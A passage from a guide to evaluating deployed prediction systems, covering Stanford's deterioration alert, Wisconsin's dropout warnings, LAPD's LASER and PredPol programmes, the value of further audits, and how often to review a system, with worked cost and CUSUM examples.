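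### Switching off one office at a time

Withholding the system from individual cases for comparison isn't always practical. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) points out that some algorithms serve a whole school, hospital or service centre, so it is hard to limit who is exposed to them. A nurse who sees an alert for one patient may well watch the next patient more closely too.

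A staged withdrawal avoids this by switching the system off for everyone in one place. If the benefits office had 12 local branches, it could put them in random order and switch the classifier off in two at a time, for a month each. Each month it would compare those two branches with the other ten and with their own earlier results. Claims in the same branch are affected by the same managers and local problems, so the result would be much less precise than if the same number of claims were independent.

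Researchers stagger a system's launch more often than its withdrawal. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* analysed 164,761 admissions at three South Korean hospitals that introduced an alert at different times. With the alert, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less common and deaths in hospital were 15% less common. These are large effects, but with only three hospitals, an unrelated improvement at one could explain much of the difference.

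The protocol for a larger trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, requires each hospital to train its staff before the alert goes live. Staff need the same preparation to work without a system before it is withdrawn. If a branch lost its classifier overnight, the test would mostly measure how well people coped with the sudden change.

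### The Stanford deterioration alert

Many systems trigger an action when a score crosses a cut-off. Cases just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical, but only those above it get the action, so comparing them is almost as good as a randomized experiment. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this design with routine hospital data to evaluate Stanford's alert.

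The Epic index calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using 31 measurements from a patient's record. When the score reached 65, Stanford's system alerted the patient's nurse and doctor and prompted them to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes. The alert didn't require any particular treatment. The hospital introduced it in four general medical units during 2021, and 9,938 adults stayed in those units while it was running, up to November 2022.

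A patient whose score peaked at 64 was probably about as ill as one whose score peaked at 66, but only the second set off an alert. Gallo and colleagues took the 963 patients whose scores peaked within 7 points of the cut-off of 65. They fitted one line to the results below the cut-off and another to those above it, giving more weight to patients closest to it, and measured the gap between the two lines at 65.

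The outcome was a call to the hospital's rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac arrest. Among patients near the cut-off, the alert cut the risk of such an event by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). It may therefore have spared one in ten of these patients, but the true figure could be one in five or fewer than one in a hundred.

The researchers found that patients with scores on either side of 65 were similar in age and other illnesses, and that scores didn't bunch at 65, as they might if somebody had manipulated them. They also repeated the analysis on patients whose scores no clinician had seen, and found no significant gap.

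The result is still fragile. It stopped being statistically significant when the researchers included patients more than 9 points from the cut-off. The alert had no detectable effect on deaths (an estimated fall of 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6). The separate results for intensive care, and for rapid response calls and cardiac arrests, were not significant either. Rapid response calls depend partly on staff decisions, so some of the drop may mean only that the nurse and doctor had already met and saw no need to call anyone else.

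The study also covers one hospital and provides no evidence about patients with scores of 30 or 90. It evaluated the alert, meeting and checklist together, so it doesn't show that the Epic index was the useful part. A hospital might get the same benefit by holding the meeting whenever a NEWS score is high.

This kind of study suits a deployer with no monitoring because it needs only stored scores and outcomes, but it has to match the question. If the benefits classifier approves claims above a score and refuses those below it, comparing claimants on either side of the cutoff shows how a refusal affects people, not whether officers would decide better. Suppose instead that the office let the classifier decide only the claims on which its confidence was at least 90%, and sent the rest to officers. Auditing claims at 89% and 91% would then compare officers with the classifier on nearly identical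 cases.

### A decade of accurate warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a risk score for each middle-school pupil. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that it ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

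It is much less clear whether the warnings kept anyone in school. The researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. The high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the confidence interval ranged from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. The state had collected nearly a decade of data on some 215,000 pupils, but only 1,888 were close enough to this cut-off to be included in the comparison.

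The state also kept no systematic record of what schools did for the pupils they were warned about, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. If the labels had little effect, nobody can tell whether the extra help didn't work or was never given. Perdomo and colleagues argued that the state could have chosen pupils just as well using information about their schools and districts, a simpler method that needs no individual scores.

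### When a system changes its own evidence

A high-risk label for a pupil ought to make itself wrong, because the school should step in and the pupil should graduate. This makes a useful system hard to tell from a bad one. Suppose a hospital alert flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and nurses prevent 30 of the 40 emergencies that would otherwise have happened among them:

| | If nobody acts on the alert | If nurses act on it |
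|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who have an emergency | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who have an emergency | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 40% | 10% |
| Share of emergencies that the alert flagged | 67% | 33% |

The nurses have halved the number of emergencies by responding to the alert. But an auditor who looked only at outcomes would count 90 false alarms and recommend switching the alert off, even though 30 of those alarms led nurses to prevent an emergency.

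Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. Developers usually test a model on a fixed distribution of cases. Here the distribution depends on the model, so they write it as *D*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the model's settings. The model's performative risk is its average error on the cases that result from using it:

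PR(*θ*) = average of loss(*Z*; *θ*) over cases *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

This effect looks like drift from the outside, and the usual response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data. That could be dangerous in the hospital example, because the new model would learn that the kind of patient being flagged rarely has an emergency. It would stop flagging them, and the emergencies would return. The next retraining would reverse the change. The paper proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable model under certain mathematical conditions, including that the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. It also gives a simple example in which the model flips back and forth forever.

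A prediction can also cause what it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, if the benefits office demanded extra documents from everyone its classifier found suspicious, some honest claimants would fail to produce them and have their claims refused, which would seem to confirm the suspicion.

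van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how such a model can hurt patients and look better for it. In their example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts who will survive six months, and treats only those with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

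With invented figures for 100 patients of each type, the results could be:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 50 | 30 |
| Correct predictions, if the model expects only the slow-growing group to survive | 120 of 200 (60%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

Twenty more patients die, but the model's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. Its AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks people by risk, also rises, from 0.60 to 0.70. A monitoring system that tracked only accuracy would show an improvement.

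A rising score can be good or bad news, depending on what the hospital did before. If it used to treat everyone and now withholds a helpful treatment from patients with a poor outlook, a rise is a sign of harm. If it used to treat no one and now treats those at high risk, a fall is a sign that the treatment works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose predicted risks match reality both before and after launch has made no difference to outcomes. Their proofs cover a deliberately simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, but the warning applies more widely.

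*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* adds that such a mistake can become permanent. If a model leads doctors to deny a group of patients a life-saving machine, nobody will notice when the machine improves enough to save them.

A random holdout solves both problems if the model scores the held-out cases without showing anyone the result. The predictions can't affect those cases, so their outcomes measure the model's accuracy. In the alert example, the holdout would show that 40% of alerts were correct. Comparing flagged patients in the holdout with other flagged patients would show that the nurses were preventing three-quarters of the emergencies in the second group.

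### Is it fair to withhold the tool?

Randomly denying people a helpful tool just to measure its effect seems wrong. *Beyond ATE* (2025) notes that a standard trial often causes a significant loss of welfare while it runs, and cites a 2000 experiment in which Amazon charged customers randomly varied prices for DVDs. The loss could be far more serious in a hospital. If the Stanford estimate is right, switching off the alert for 100 patients near the cut-off would lead to about ten more emergencies or transfers.

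Staff may act on this objection themselves. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested a display of patients' changing risk that was on for some beds and off for others. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and sicker patients tended to end up where the display was on. The trial found no improvement in outcomes, but the moves had weakened the comparison.

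Withholding the tool from some patients in a trial is defensible when nobody yet knows whether it helps. At the two non-teaching hospitals in the Yale kidney trial, 15.6% of patients died when their doctors received the alert, compared with 8.6% when they didn't. Those hospitals had only 765 of the 6,030 patients, and a difference in one part of a trial can be due to chance. Still, withholding the alert there may have been safer, and nobody would have had reason to suspect this without the trial.

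This reply is convincing for the benefits classifier. The office has no evidence that the classifier outperforms its officers. A panel will review every held-out claim on which the two disagree, so it can correct most mistakes before they do much harm. Held-out claimants mainly risk a short delay, which the office can limit by moving their claims up the queue.

The case for temporarily switching off a system is weaker for a hospital alert, because nobody can undo a missed emergency and there is already some evidence that the alert helps. The hospital should start by comparing patients who score just above and just below the alert threshold, which withholds nothing from anyone. Stanford's ethics board did not require patients' consent for a study of this kind there. If the answer is still unclear, switching the alert off briefly can be justified, provided that nurses carry out full observations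 on every patient and someone outside the project checks the results each week and has the authority to switch it back on.

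## How can costs be weighed when the error rate is uncertain?

Even after audits and comparisons, the benefits office will have only a range for its classifier's error rate, but must still decide whether to keep paying for the classifier. A break-even calculation shows how high the error rate can go before the classifier costs more than it saves. A second calculation shows whether the office should pay for a narrower range before it decides.

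### The break-even error rate

Suppose the classifier saves $4 a claim, mostly in officers' time. A wrong decision costs $100 on average, including the appeal, the correction and the harm to the claimant. Officers deciding by hand would get 1% of claims wrong. If *e* is the classifier's error rate:

gain per claim = $4 − $100 × (*e* − 1%)

Only errors beyond 1% count against the classifier, because officers would have made that many anyway. The savings equal the cost of the extra mistakes at the break-even error rate, *e* = 1% + $4 ÷ $100 = 5%.

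The audit of 300 claims gave an error rate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 6.9%:

| True error rate | Gain per claim | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | $2.70 | $108,000 |
| 4% | $1.00 | $40,000 |
| 5% | $0 | $0 |
| 6.9% | −$1.90 | −$76,000 |

The audit favours keeping the classifier, but the office could still be losing $76,000 a month.

The other inputs are uncertain too, and the break-even rate depends heavily on them:

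| Cost of a wrong decision | Break-even if officers get 1% wrong | If officers get 2% wrong | If officers get 3% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| $100 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| $200 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| $400 | 2% | 3% | 4% |

If a wrong decision costs $200 rather than the estimated $100, and officers get 1% of decisions wrong, a classifier with a 4% error rate loses $80,000 a month instead of gaining $40,000. The office could check the $100 estimate by tracing 50 wrong decisions and adding up what each one cost the office and the claimant. This may well be more useful than auditing another 50 claims.

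Some managers would add a cost for blame. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) counts an extra cost when people attribute a poor decision to the AI, and argues that avoiding AI is often rational even when using it would improve outcomes. If blame added $20 to each of the classifier's mistakes, the break-even rate would fall from 5% to about 4.2%. The office should list this cost separately because it falls mainly on managers, not claimants. The risk of blame also gives managers a reason not to measure the error rate, since people can't blame the classifier for mistakes they don't know about.

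### Is it worth paying for more reviews?

Value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding now. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) explains how health researchers use it. A decision-maker who cares only about average results should pick the option that currently has the best expected result, however uncertain that result is. The uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to pay for more evidence.

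The first step is to find an upper limit, by asking what it would be worth to know the error rate exactly. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) defines this limit, for medical prediction models, as the expected loss from not knowing for certain whether a model helps. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, give a method that a simple audit can borrow:

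1. Describe what the office believes about the error rate. If every rate was equally likely before the audit, then 12 wrong decisions and 288 correct ones lead to a Beta(13, 289) distribution, with an average of 13 ÷ 302 = 4.3%.
2. Find the best choice today. At an average of 4.3%, the classifier gains about $0.70 a claim, so the office should keep it.
3. Find how often that choice would be wrong, and by how much. There is a 25.7% chance that the true rate is above 5%. In those cases it averages 5.838%, so keeping the classifier loses $0.838 a claim.
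4. Multiply the two: 25.7% × $0.838 = $0.215 a claim.
5. Multiply by the number of claims the decision affects. Over a year, 480,000 × $0.215 is about $103,000.

The office should therefore never pay more than about $103,000 to find out the error rate. This limit depends on how much weight the office gives its beliefs from before the audit. If it gives them none, the distribution becomes Beta(12, 288) and the limit falls to about $66,000.

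Reviewing another 1,700 claims at $20 each would cost $34,000, which is below either limit. That doesn't prove the reviews are worthwhile, because no sample gives perfect knowledge. The office also has to estimate what a sample of a given size is worth. It does this by averaging over the results the sample might produce and counting a gain only where the result would lead it to switch the classifier off. Starting from Beta(13, 289), and assuming the results arrive at once and apply for a year, the values are roughly:

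| Extra reviews | Cost | Value over a year | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $6,000 | $51,000 | $45,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $81,000 | $61,000 |
| 1,700 | $34,000 | $89,000 | $55,000 |

All three options are worth buying, but 1,000 reviews is the best. Going from 1,000 to 1,700 would cost another $14,000 and add only about $8,000 in value. Delay reduces the value further, because the office gains nothing until the reviews are finished. Four officers would need nearly a month for 1,700 reviews, which would cut the value of the reviews by about $7,000.

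If the error rate stayed at 4% across all 2,000 claims, the interval would narrow to about 3.2% to 4.95%, just below the break-even rate of 5%. An office that trusts its cost estimates doesn't need the whole interval to be below 5%, because keeping the classifier would lose only 10 cents a claim if the true rate were 5.1%. But an overseer may reasonably insist on an interval entirely below 5% if the $100 estimate could be too low.

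The time horizon can change the answer. If the vendor's contract ends in three months, perfect knowledge is worth only about $26,000, so 1,700 reviews would cost more than they could be worth. Fenwick and colleagues found that published studies tend to use one year and then 10 to 20 years, without clear justification, and they recommend showing the results for several horizons.

More evidence has no value if it can't change the decision. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) makes this point about AI agents choosing whether to fix a failing plan or start again. Checking how badly the plan has failed is useful only if the result could fall on either side of the threshold for starting again. Suppose a wrong decision at the benefits office cost only $20. The break-even error rate would be 21%, far above any rate the audit makes plausible, and the office could stop at 300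 reviews. A firm with a meeting summariser will often be in the same position.

### Keep it, keep it while testing, or use it only in a test

Health services face a similar choice with new treatments. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advised England's health service on which ones to fund, often when the evidence was thin. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework*, set out four answers NICE could give, each of which has an equivalent for an AI system:

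| NICE's answer | Equivalent at the benefits office | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Keep the classifier without a special study | It should pay for itself, and more research would cost more than it is worth |
| Approval with research | Keep it for all claims while measuring it | It should pay for itself, and the office can still learn what it needs |
| Only in research | Use it only on claims in a controlled test | Normal use would prevent the test, or commit money the office can't get back |
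| Reject | Switch it off | It should lose money, and more research isn't worthwhile |

An expected gain is therefore not enough to justify approval. If normal use would make the necessary research impossible, decision-makers have to weigh the people who benefit today against those who would benefit later from better evidence. This often happens with medicines. Once NICE approves a drug, the manufacturer has little reason to pay for another trial, and doctors may think it unethical to withhold the drug from half the patients.

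Continued use of an AI system can also destroy the chance to learn, because officers may lose the skill of deciding claims by hand or staff may refuse to work without the tool.

Approval with research fits the benefits office well because it can still audit claims and send some to officers at random while the classifier runs. The office should start the comparison with officers before the audit, because the chance to make that comparison is disappearing, while it can audit the classifier's decisions at any time.

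Spending that can't be recovered is another reason to wait. Suppose the classifier needs a $200,000 upgrade to stay in use. There is about a 24% chance that 1,700 more reviews would lead the office to switch it off, so paying for the upgrade now would waste about $48,000 on average. Waiting a month for the results costs about $28,000 in expected savings, so the office should wait and run the classifier in the background on copies of claims in the meantime. Claxton and colleagues also ask whether other uncertainties will resolve with time. If the vendor plans to replace the model in two months, a long study of the current version may be out of date before it ends.

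When approval is conditional on further research, that research can easily fail to happen or fail to answer the question. Claxton and colleagues describe a British scheme for multiple sclerosis drugs that collected data on treated patients but had no control group, which made it difficult to tell whether the drugs worked. They also note that NICE couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw a treatment because a promised study hadn't happened. A deployer should therefore secure the reviewers, the budget and the comparison group before agreeing to keep a system in use on the condition that somebody measures it.

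The framework allows NICE to reject a treatment, even a free one, if there is serious doubt about whether it works or does harm. The same reasoning applies to software that is free of charge.

### Two police programmes in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began using two data-driven programmes in 2011. Operation LASER, which was meant to reduce gun and gang violence, relied more on analysts and databases than on AI. Crime analysts scored people on a points system, listed the highest scorers as "chronic offenders", and mapped zones for extra patrols. The department used PredPol, the software that Plainfield later bought, to predict vehicle thefts and thefts from vehicles.

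Both programmes started with some evidence in their favour. LASER's research partner reported that homicides in Newton, the pilot area, fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, but the firm had helped design LASER and received about $413,000 of its grant money. The evidence for PredPol was better. A trial that included three Los Angeles areas found that patrols sent to its predicted locations cut expected crime by 7.4%, twice the reduction from patrols sent to locations chosen by analysts.

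The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General reviewed both programmes at the commission's request. By then LASER covered 16 of the city's 21 police areas, and the office knew of no later study of whether it worked (*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, 2019).

The department had not neglected tracking altogether. GPS devices in patrol cars and codes that officers typed in recorded how long police spent in each target location. The department called this time "dosage", and its dashboards displayed dosage beside crime figures. The inspectors praised the design of the dashboards but found serious problems with the data:

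- About 51% of the 138,498 hours logged in LASER zones in 2018 came from parked cars with nobody in them. Three zones had a police building inside them.
- Two systems disagreed about PredPol. For one area, Devonshire, the department's dashboard showed 3,877 hours in 2018 and PredPol's own site showed 901. For another, Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373.
- About 74% of visits to PredPol locations in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, so many officers were probably just driving past.

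Better records of dosage would not have shown whether the programmes worked, because dosage measures only usage. The department also needed to know how much crime there would have been without the patrols. Violent crime fell by 5% inside LASER zones from 2017 to 2018, but also by 4% outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven areas and the same or worse in six. For PredPol, reported dosage rose by 41% while vehicle crime fell by 3%. The inspector general cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any of these figures.

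The records on people were worse. The offender database held 637 names, and 112 of them had no points. Among those with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime. For about half of the recorded events, such as stops and arrests, the inspectors couldn't tell whether they had happened because of LASER.

The Los Angeles Police Department suspended the offender list in August 2018, but the public didn't learn of this until March 2019. The department ended LASER that April. A spokesman said of the data, "It was inconsistent. We're pulling back," according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). The day before the decision, police chief Michel Moore had credited the programmes with the lowest crime rates in years. According to MyNewsLA, Moore said the department dropped the offender list because the results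 didn't justify continuing amid criticism and doubts about fairness.

PredPol's data were also inconsistent, but the department kept using it for another year. In a memo dated 15 April 2020, Moore ended the use of PredPol immediately and blamed the city's financial crisis and the pandemic, BuzzFeed News reported. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against the software, said the real cause was community organising. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes Moore as saying PredPol would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and reports that he expected the department's analysts to do the work with similar tools.

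Cost could well have been a real reason for dropping PredPol. The inspector general had reported in 2019 that the department was getting it free, so a large bill would have changed the calculation. But PredPol had always taken officers' time, and the department had no good estimate of the crimes it prevented to weigh against that time or a bill. While the software was in use, the department could have sent officers to the predicted locations on randomly chosen days and compared the crime figures. Instead, it kept PredPol while it was free and dropped it when money was short, without finding out whether it worked.

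### Harms that have no agreed price

Campaigners in Los Angeles objected to weighing the programmes' costs against any benefit, such as preventing car thefts. Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition said that bringing back a programme that violates human rights would be "completely, completely unacceptable", according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*.

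Garcia's principle is right for a system that breaks the law or discriminates, which a deployer should stop however much money it saves. It doesn't settle the benefits office's choice, because officers also wrongly refuse claims, and the money spent on deciding claims by hand could pay for something else that claimants need. Instead of agreeing on the cost of a wrong decision, the office can calculate the cost at which the classifier breaks even, which is about $133 at a 4% error rate. It can then ask claimants' groups whether a wrong decision does more harm than that. If most of the mistakes leave families without income for weeks, it obviously does.

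Hospitals can weigh these costs without expressing them in money. Sadatsafavi and colleagues describe a measure called net benefit, which weighs needless responses against correct ones based on the lowest risk at which staff would act. A ward that responds to any patient with at least a 10% risk of an emergency treats one correct response as making up for nine needless ones. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients would have an emergency if nobody acted, and an alert flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 60. Responding to the alert produces 40 correct responses and 60 needless ones, so its net benefit is 40 − 60 ÷ 9, or about 33 per 1,000 patients. Responding to everyone scores 60 − 940 ÷ 9, or about −44, and responding to nobody scores zero. The alert is therefore the best of the three, provided that staff accept the 10% threshold.

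### Averages can hide who pays

At a 4% error rate, the classifier saves the benefits office $160,000 each month but makes 1,200 more wrong decisions than officers would, which cost $120,000. If claimants bear three-quarters of that cost, the office is $130,000 better off and the claimants are $90,000 worse off. The net gain is $40,000, but the claimants who bear the losses never agreed to them. The office should report the two amounts separately, and could use some of its savings to pay for faster appeals and compensation.

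An average can also hide the cases on which a system should not be used. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) studies people who know an AI's average reliability but not how reliable it is on the task in front of them. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 2% of claims from employees and 12% of claims from self-employed people, who make up a fifth of claimants:

| | Claims a month | Error rate | Gain per month |
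|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 32,000 | 2% | $96,000 |
| Self-employed people | 8,000 | 12% | −$56,000 |
| Everyone | 40,000 | 4% | $40,000 |

If savings and officers' error rates are the same for both groups, sending every self-employed claim to an officer would raise the gain from $40,000 to $96,000. It would also prevent most of the mistakes on that group's claims. The office would miss this option if it compared only the overall error rate with the break-even rate.

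### Money already spent

Managers who have spent heavily on a system may keep it because they don't want the money to have been wasted. Techdirt's *LAPD's Failed Predictive Policing Program The Latest COVID-19 Victim* (2020) gave this as one of two explanations for the LAPD's long use of predictive policing. The other was that the software was a convenient scapegoat for biased policing. The spending explanation was a commentator's guess, and the department was getting PredPol free by 2019, so habit or reputation may have mattered more than money.

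The decision should take into account the future cost of switching the system off, but not past spending. If the benefits classifier is wrong on 7% of claims, it loses $80,000 a month whether the office paid $50,000 or $5 million to build it. Suppose instead that the error rate is 6%, so the classifier loses $40,000 a month, and that recruiting and training officers to replace it would cost $300,000. Switching it off would pay for itself in seven and a half months, which is worthwhile if the office expects to decide claims for years, but not if a new benefit will replace this one in the spring.

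### Cost as an excuse

A deployer can cite cost to avoid finding out whether its system did harm. When the LAPD stopped using PredPol for lack of money, it didn't have to say whether the software had worked or whether the campaigners were right. Without those answers, it had little basis for judging the similar tools its analysts would use instead.

Cost can also be an excuse for not measuring. A manager who assumes a wrong decision costs $20 can make more reviews look like a waste of money, and the people who would dispute that figure may never see it. The office should publish the figures it uses, and someone who doesn't benefit from the savings should estimate the cost of a mistake. The auditors should report the error rate before anyone discusses the budget. If the office then switches the classifier off to save money, it should still publish what the audit found and reopen the refusals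 that may have been wrong.

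## How often should the system be reviewed, and what should force a review?

Nobody has settled how often a deployer should review an AI system. Rao and colleagues list the right interval among the open questions in monitoring. Experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) could not agree on how often to update a model of AI risks, but most thought new evidence should prompt an update, not just a fixed schedule.

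Review frequency varies widely. New York City requires yearly audits of some hiring tools. The team behind a veterinary classifier described in *Anna* compares its predictions with final diagnoses about every six months. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) recommends at least quarterly audits for a tool that labels public comments about homelessness, if a city's public dashboards depend on the labels. Most clinical AI tools never get a systematic second evaluation, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*.

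A deployer can work out its own review interval from how fast harm builds up, how fast it can collect evidence, and how often the system or the context it is used in changes.

### How fast harm builds up

If the benefits classifier's error rate rises from 4% to 8%, it will make 1,600 extra wrong decisions a month. If the rise comes just after a review, 4,800 extra wrong decisions will build up before the next one on a quarterly schedule, and 19,200 could build up on a yearly schedule. On average, a rise will come halfway between reviews and cause half as many. A firm that summarises 400 meetings a month would get only 16 extra bad summaries a month from the same rise, so it can wait much longer between reviews.

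### How fast evidence builds up

Frequent reviews are of little use if each one has too few cases to reveal a problem. If the office compares one month's sample of 300 claims with the next month's, using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, it will detect a rise from 4% to 8% only a little over half the time. It has several ways to do better:

| Comparison | Chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 8% | Reviewing time for the new sample |
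|---|---|---|
| 300 claims with the previous month's 300 | 54% | 100 hours |
| 600 claims with the previous month's 600 | 83% | 200 hours |
| 1,000 claims with the previous month's 1,000 | 96% | 333 hours |
| 300 claims with the previous six months' 1,800 | 81% | 100 hours |
| Three months' 900 claims with the previous three months' 900 | 95% | 300 hours, over three months |

Comparing each new sample with the previous six months gives the most benefit for the effort, because officers have already checked the earlier claims. It works only if the error rate was stable during those six months, since a slow rise would also raise the baseline. Pooling three months of new samples is more reliable, but by then the classifier will have made the 4,800 extra mistakes.

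Small rises are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 4% to 5%, the office would need about 6,700 claims in each sample, which would take more than 2,200 hours to review.

### How often the system changes

An audit result can go out of date when the vendor changes the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether and how much to invest in invented startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, vendors had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the test. The fourth had kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

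The prompts were identical in both years. The 2025 test didn't record which model had answered each request, so the cause of the change in the fourth model is uncertain. The preference for elite universities appeared in every model tested, including the replacements, but its size varied. A deployer may therefore still learn from an old audit what kind of bias to look for, but not how large it is now.

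A model can also become less accurate when its vendor hasn't changed it. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research by Vela and colleagues that found worsening performance in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. It warns that this is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will get worse. The benefits office can't apply the figure to its classifier either, but it would be unwise to assume that the classifier's accuracy will stay the same.

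### Calculating an interval

If a review costs *C* and the office holds one every *T* months, reviewing costs *C*/*T* a month. Suppose a rise in errors happens *r* times a month on average, does *H* of extra harm each month, and lasts until the next review. The average delay is *T*/2, so the expected harm is *r* × *H* × *T*/2 a month. Longer intervals reduce the first cost and increase the second. Their total is lowest when:

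*T* = √(2*C* ÷ (*r* × *H*))

For the benefits office, reviewing 300 claims at $20 each costs $6,000. At $100 per wrong decision, a rise in the error rate to 8% does $160,000 of harm a month. If such a rise happens about once a year and every review detects it, the best interval between reviews is √(12,000 ÷ 13,333), or 0.95 months. If each review has an 81% chance of detecting it, as in the pooled comparison, the best interval is slightly over three weeks, so monthly reviews are about right.

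Suppose a review of the meeting summariser costs $1,500 and a rise in its errors would cost the firm $500 a month. If such rises again happen about once a year, the best interval between reviews is eight and a half months.

The office has never measured how often its classifier gets worse, so it has to guess. An error in that guess matters less because the best interval between reviews grows only with the square root of the time between large declines. If the classifier got much worse every four years instead of every year, the best interval would only double, to about two months.

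*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends checking a safety claim more often if the things it depends on change quickly. The office could check error rates every month and review its estimate of what an error costs once a year.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed, which is tolerable for a single test. But an office that runs 12 independent tests a year has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, and one that runs them weekly has a 93% chance.

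Factories solved this problem long ago with statistical process control, a set of methods for watching a process continuously. Hospitals now use it widely too, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025). The simplest method is a control chart:

1. Estimate the normal error rate from several months of audits. Suppose it is 4%, or 12 errors in 300 claims.
2. Set a limit three standard deviations above it. One standard deviation here is about 3.4 errors, so the limit is about 22.
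3. Plot each month's errors, and investigate if there are 23 or more.

With a stable error rate of 4%, this gives a false alarm about once in 33 years. But it looks at each month separately, so it is slow to notice a small, lasting rise. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from month to month:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. Each month, add the number of errors and subtract 15, which is a little more than the normal 12.
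3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Investigate if the total reaches 10.

Suppose five monthly samples contain 14, 17, 19, 16 and 20 errors. The running total goes 0, 2, 6, 7, 12, so the CUSUM raises an alarm in the fifth month. The control chart never does, because no month reaches 23 errors.

| | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | About 33 years | About 32 years |
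| Average time to detect a rise to 8% | 1.6 months | 1.7 months |
| Average time to detect a rise to 6% | 7 months | 4 months |

The CUSUM is therefore the better choice for the office, which can run it in a spreadsheet. More elaborate versions exist for models whose predictions influence what staff do. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) tested one in simulations, with the false-alarm rate set at 10% in advance. That version ran in seconds, while a Bayesian alternative took hours.

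Both methods depend on an accurate normal rate. If the true rate had been 5% from the start, the CUSUM would typically signal a rise falsely after little more than a year. The office should base the normal rate on at least 1,000 claims. It should also keep a separate running total for refusals, because a fall in wrongful payments could offset a rise in wrongful refusals and leave the overall rate unchanged.

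### Events that should force a review

Some events should lead to a review at once, even if the last one was a week ago. A review trigger is an event or threshold, fixed in advance, that forces a review whatever the calendar says. The benefits office might use these:

| Trigger | Example threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any change | Run both versions on the same 1,000 claims, and have officers check those where they differ |
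| New user group | A new type of claim, or a group's share of claims rising by 5 percentage points | Check 150 claims from that group |
| More complaints | Successful appeals 20% above their six-month average | Read the appeals and look for a common cause |
| Change in overrides | Officers overriding fewer than 3% or more than 8% of refusals | Audit overridden and accepted refusals separately |
| Serious incident | A wrong refusal that contributed to an eviction or a hospital admission | Within two working days, search for other claims with the same fault |
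| Change in law | Any change to a rule the classifier applies | Send the affected claims to officers until the classifier passes a new audit |

The thresholds have to allow for chance. If the office normally has 300 successful appeals a month, the number will often vary by about 17 in either direction. An extra 60 would be hard to explain by chance. The override trigger covers falls as well as rises because a fall may mean that officers have stopped reading the files.

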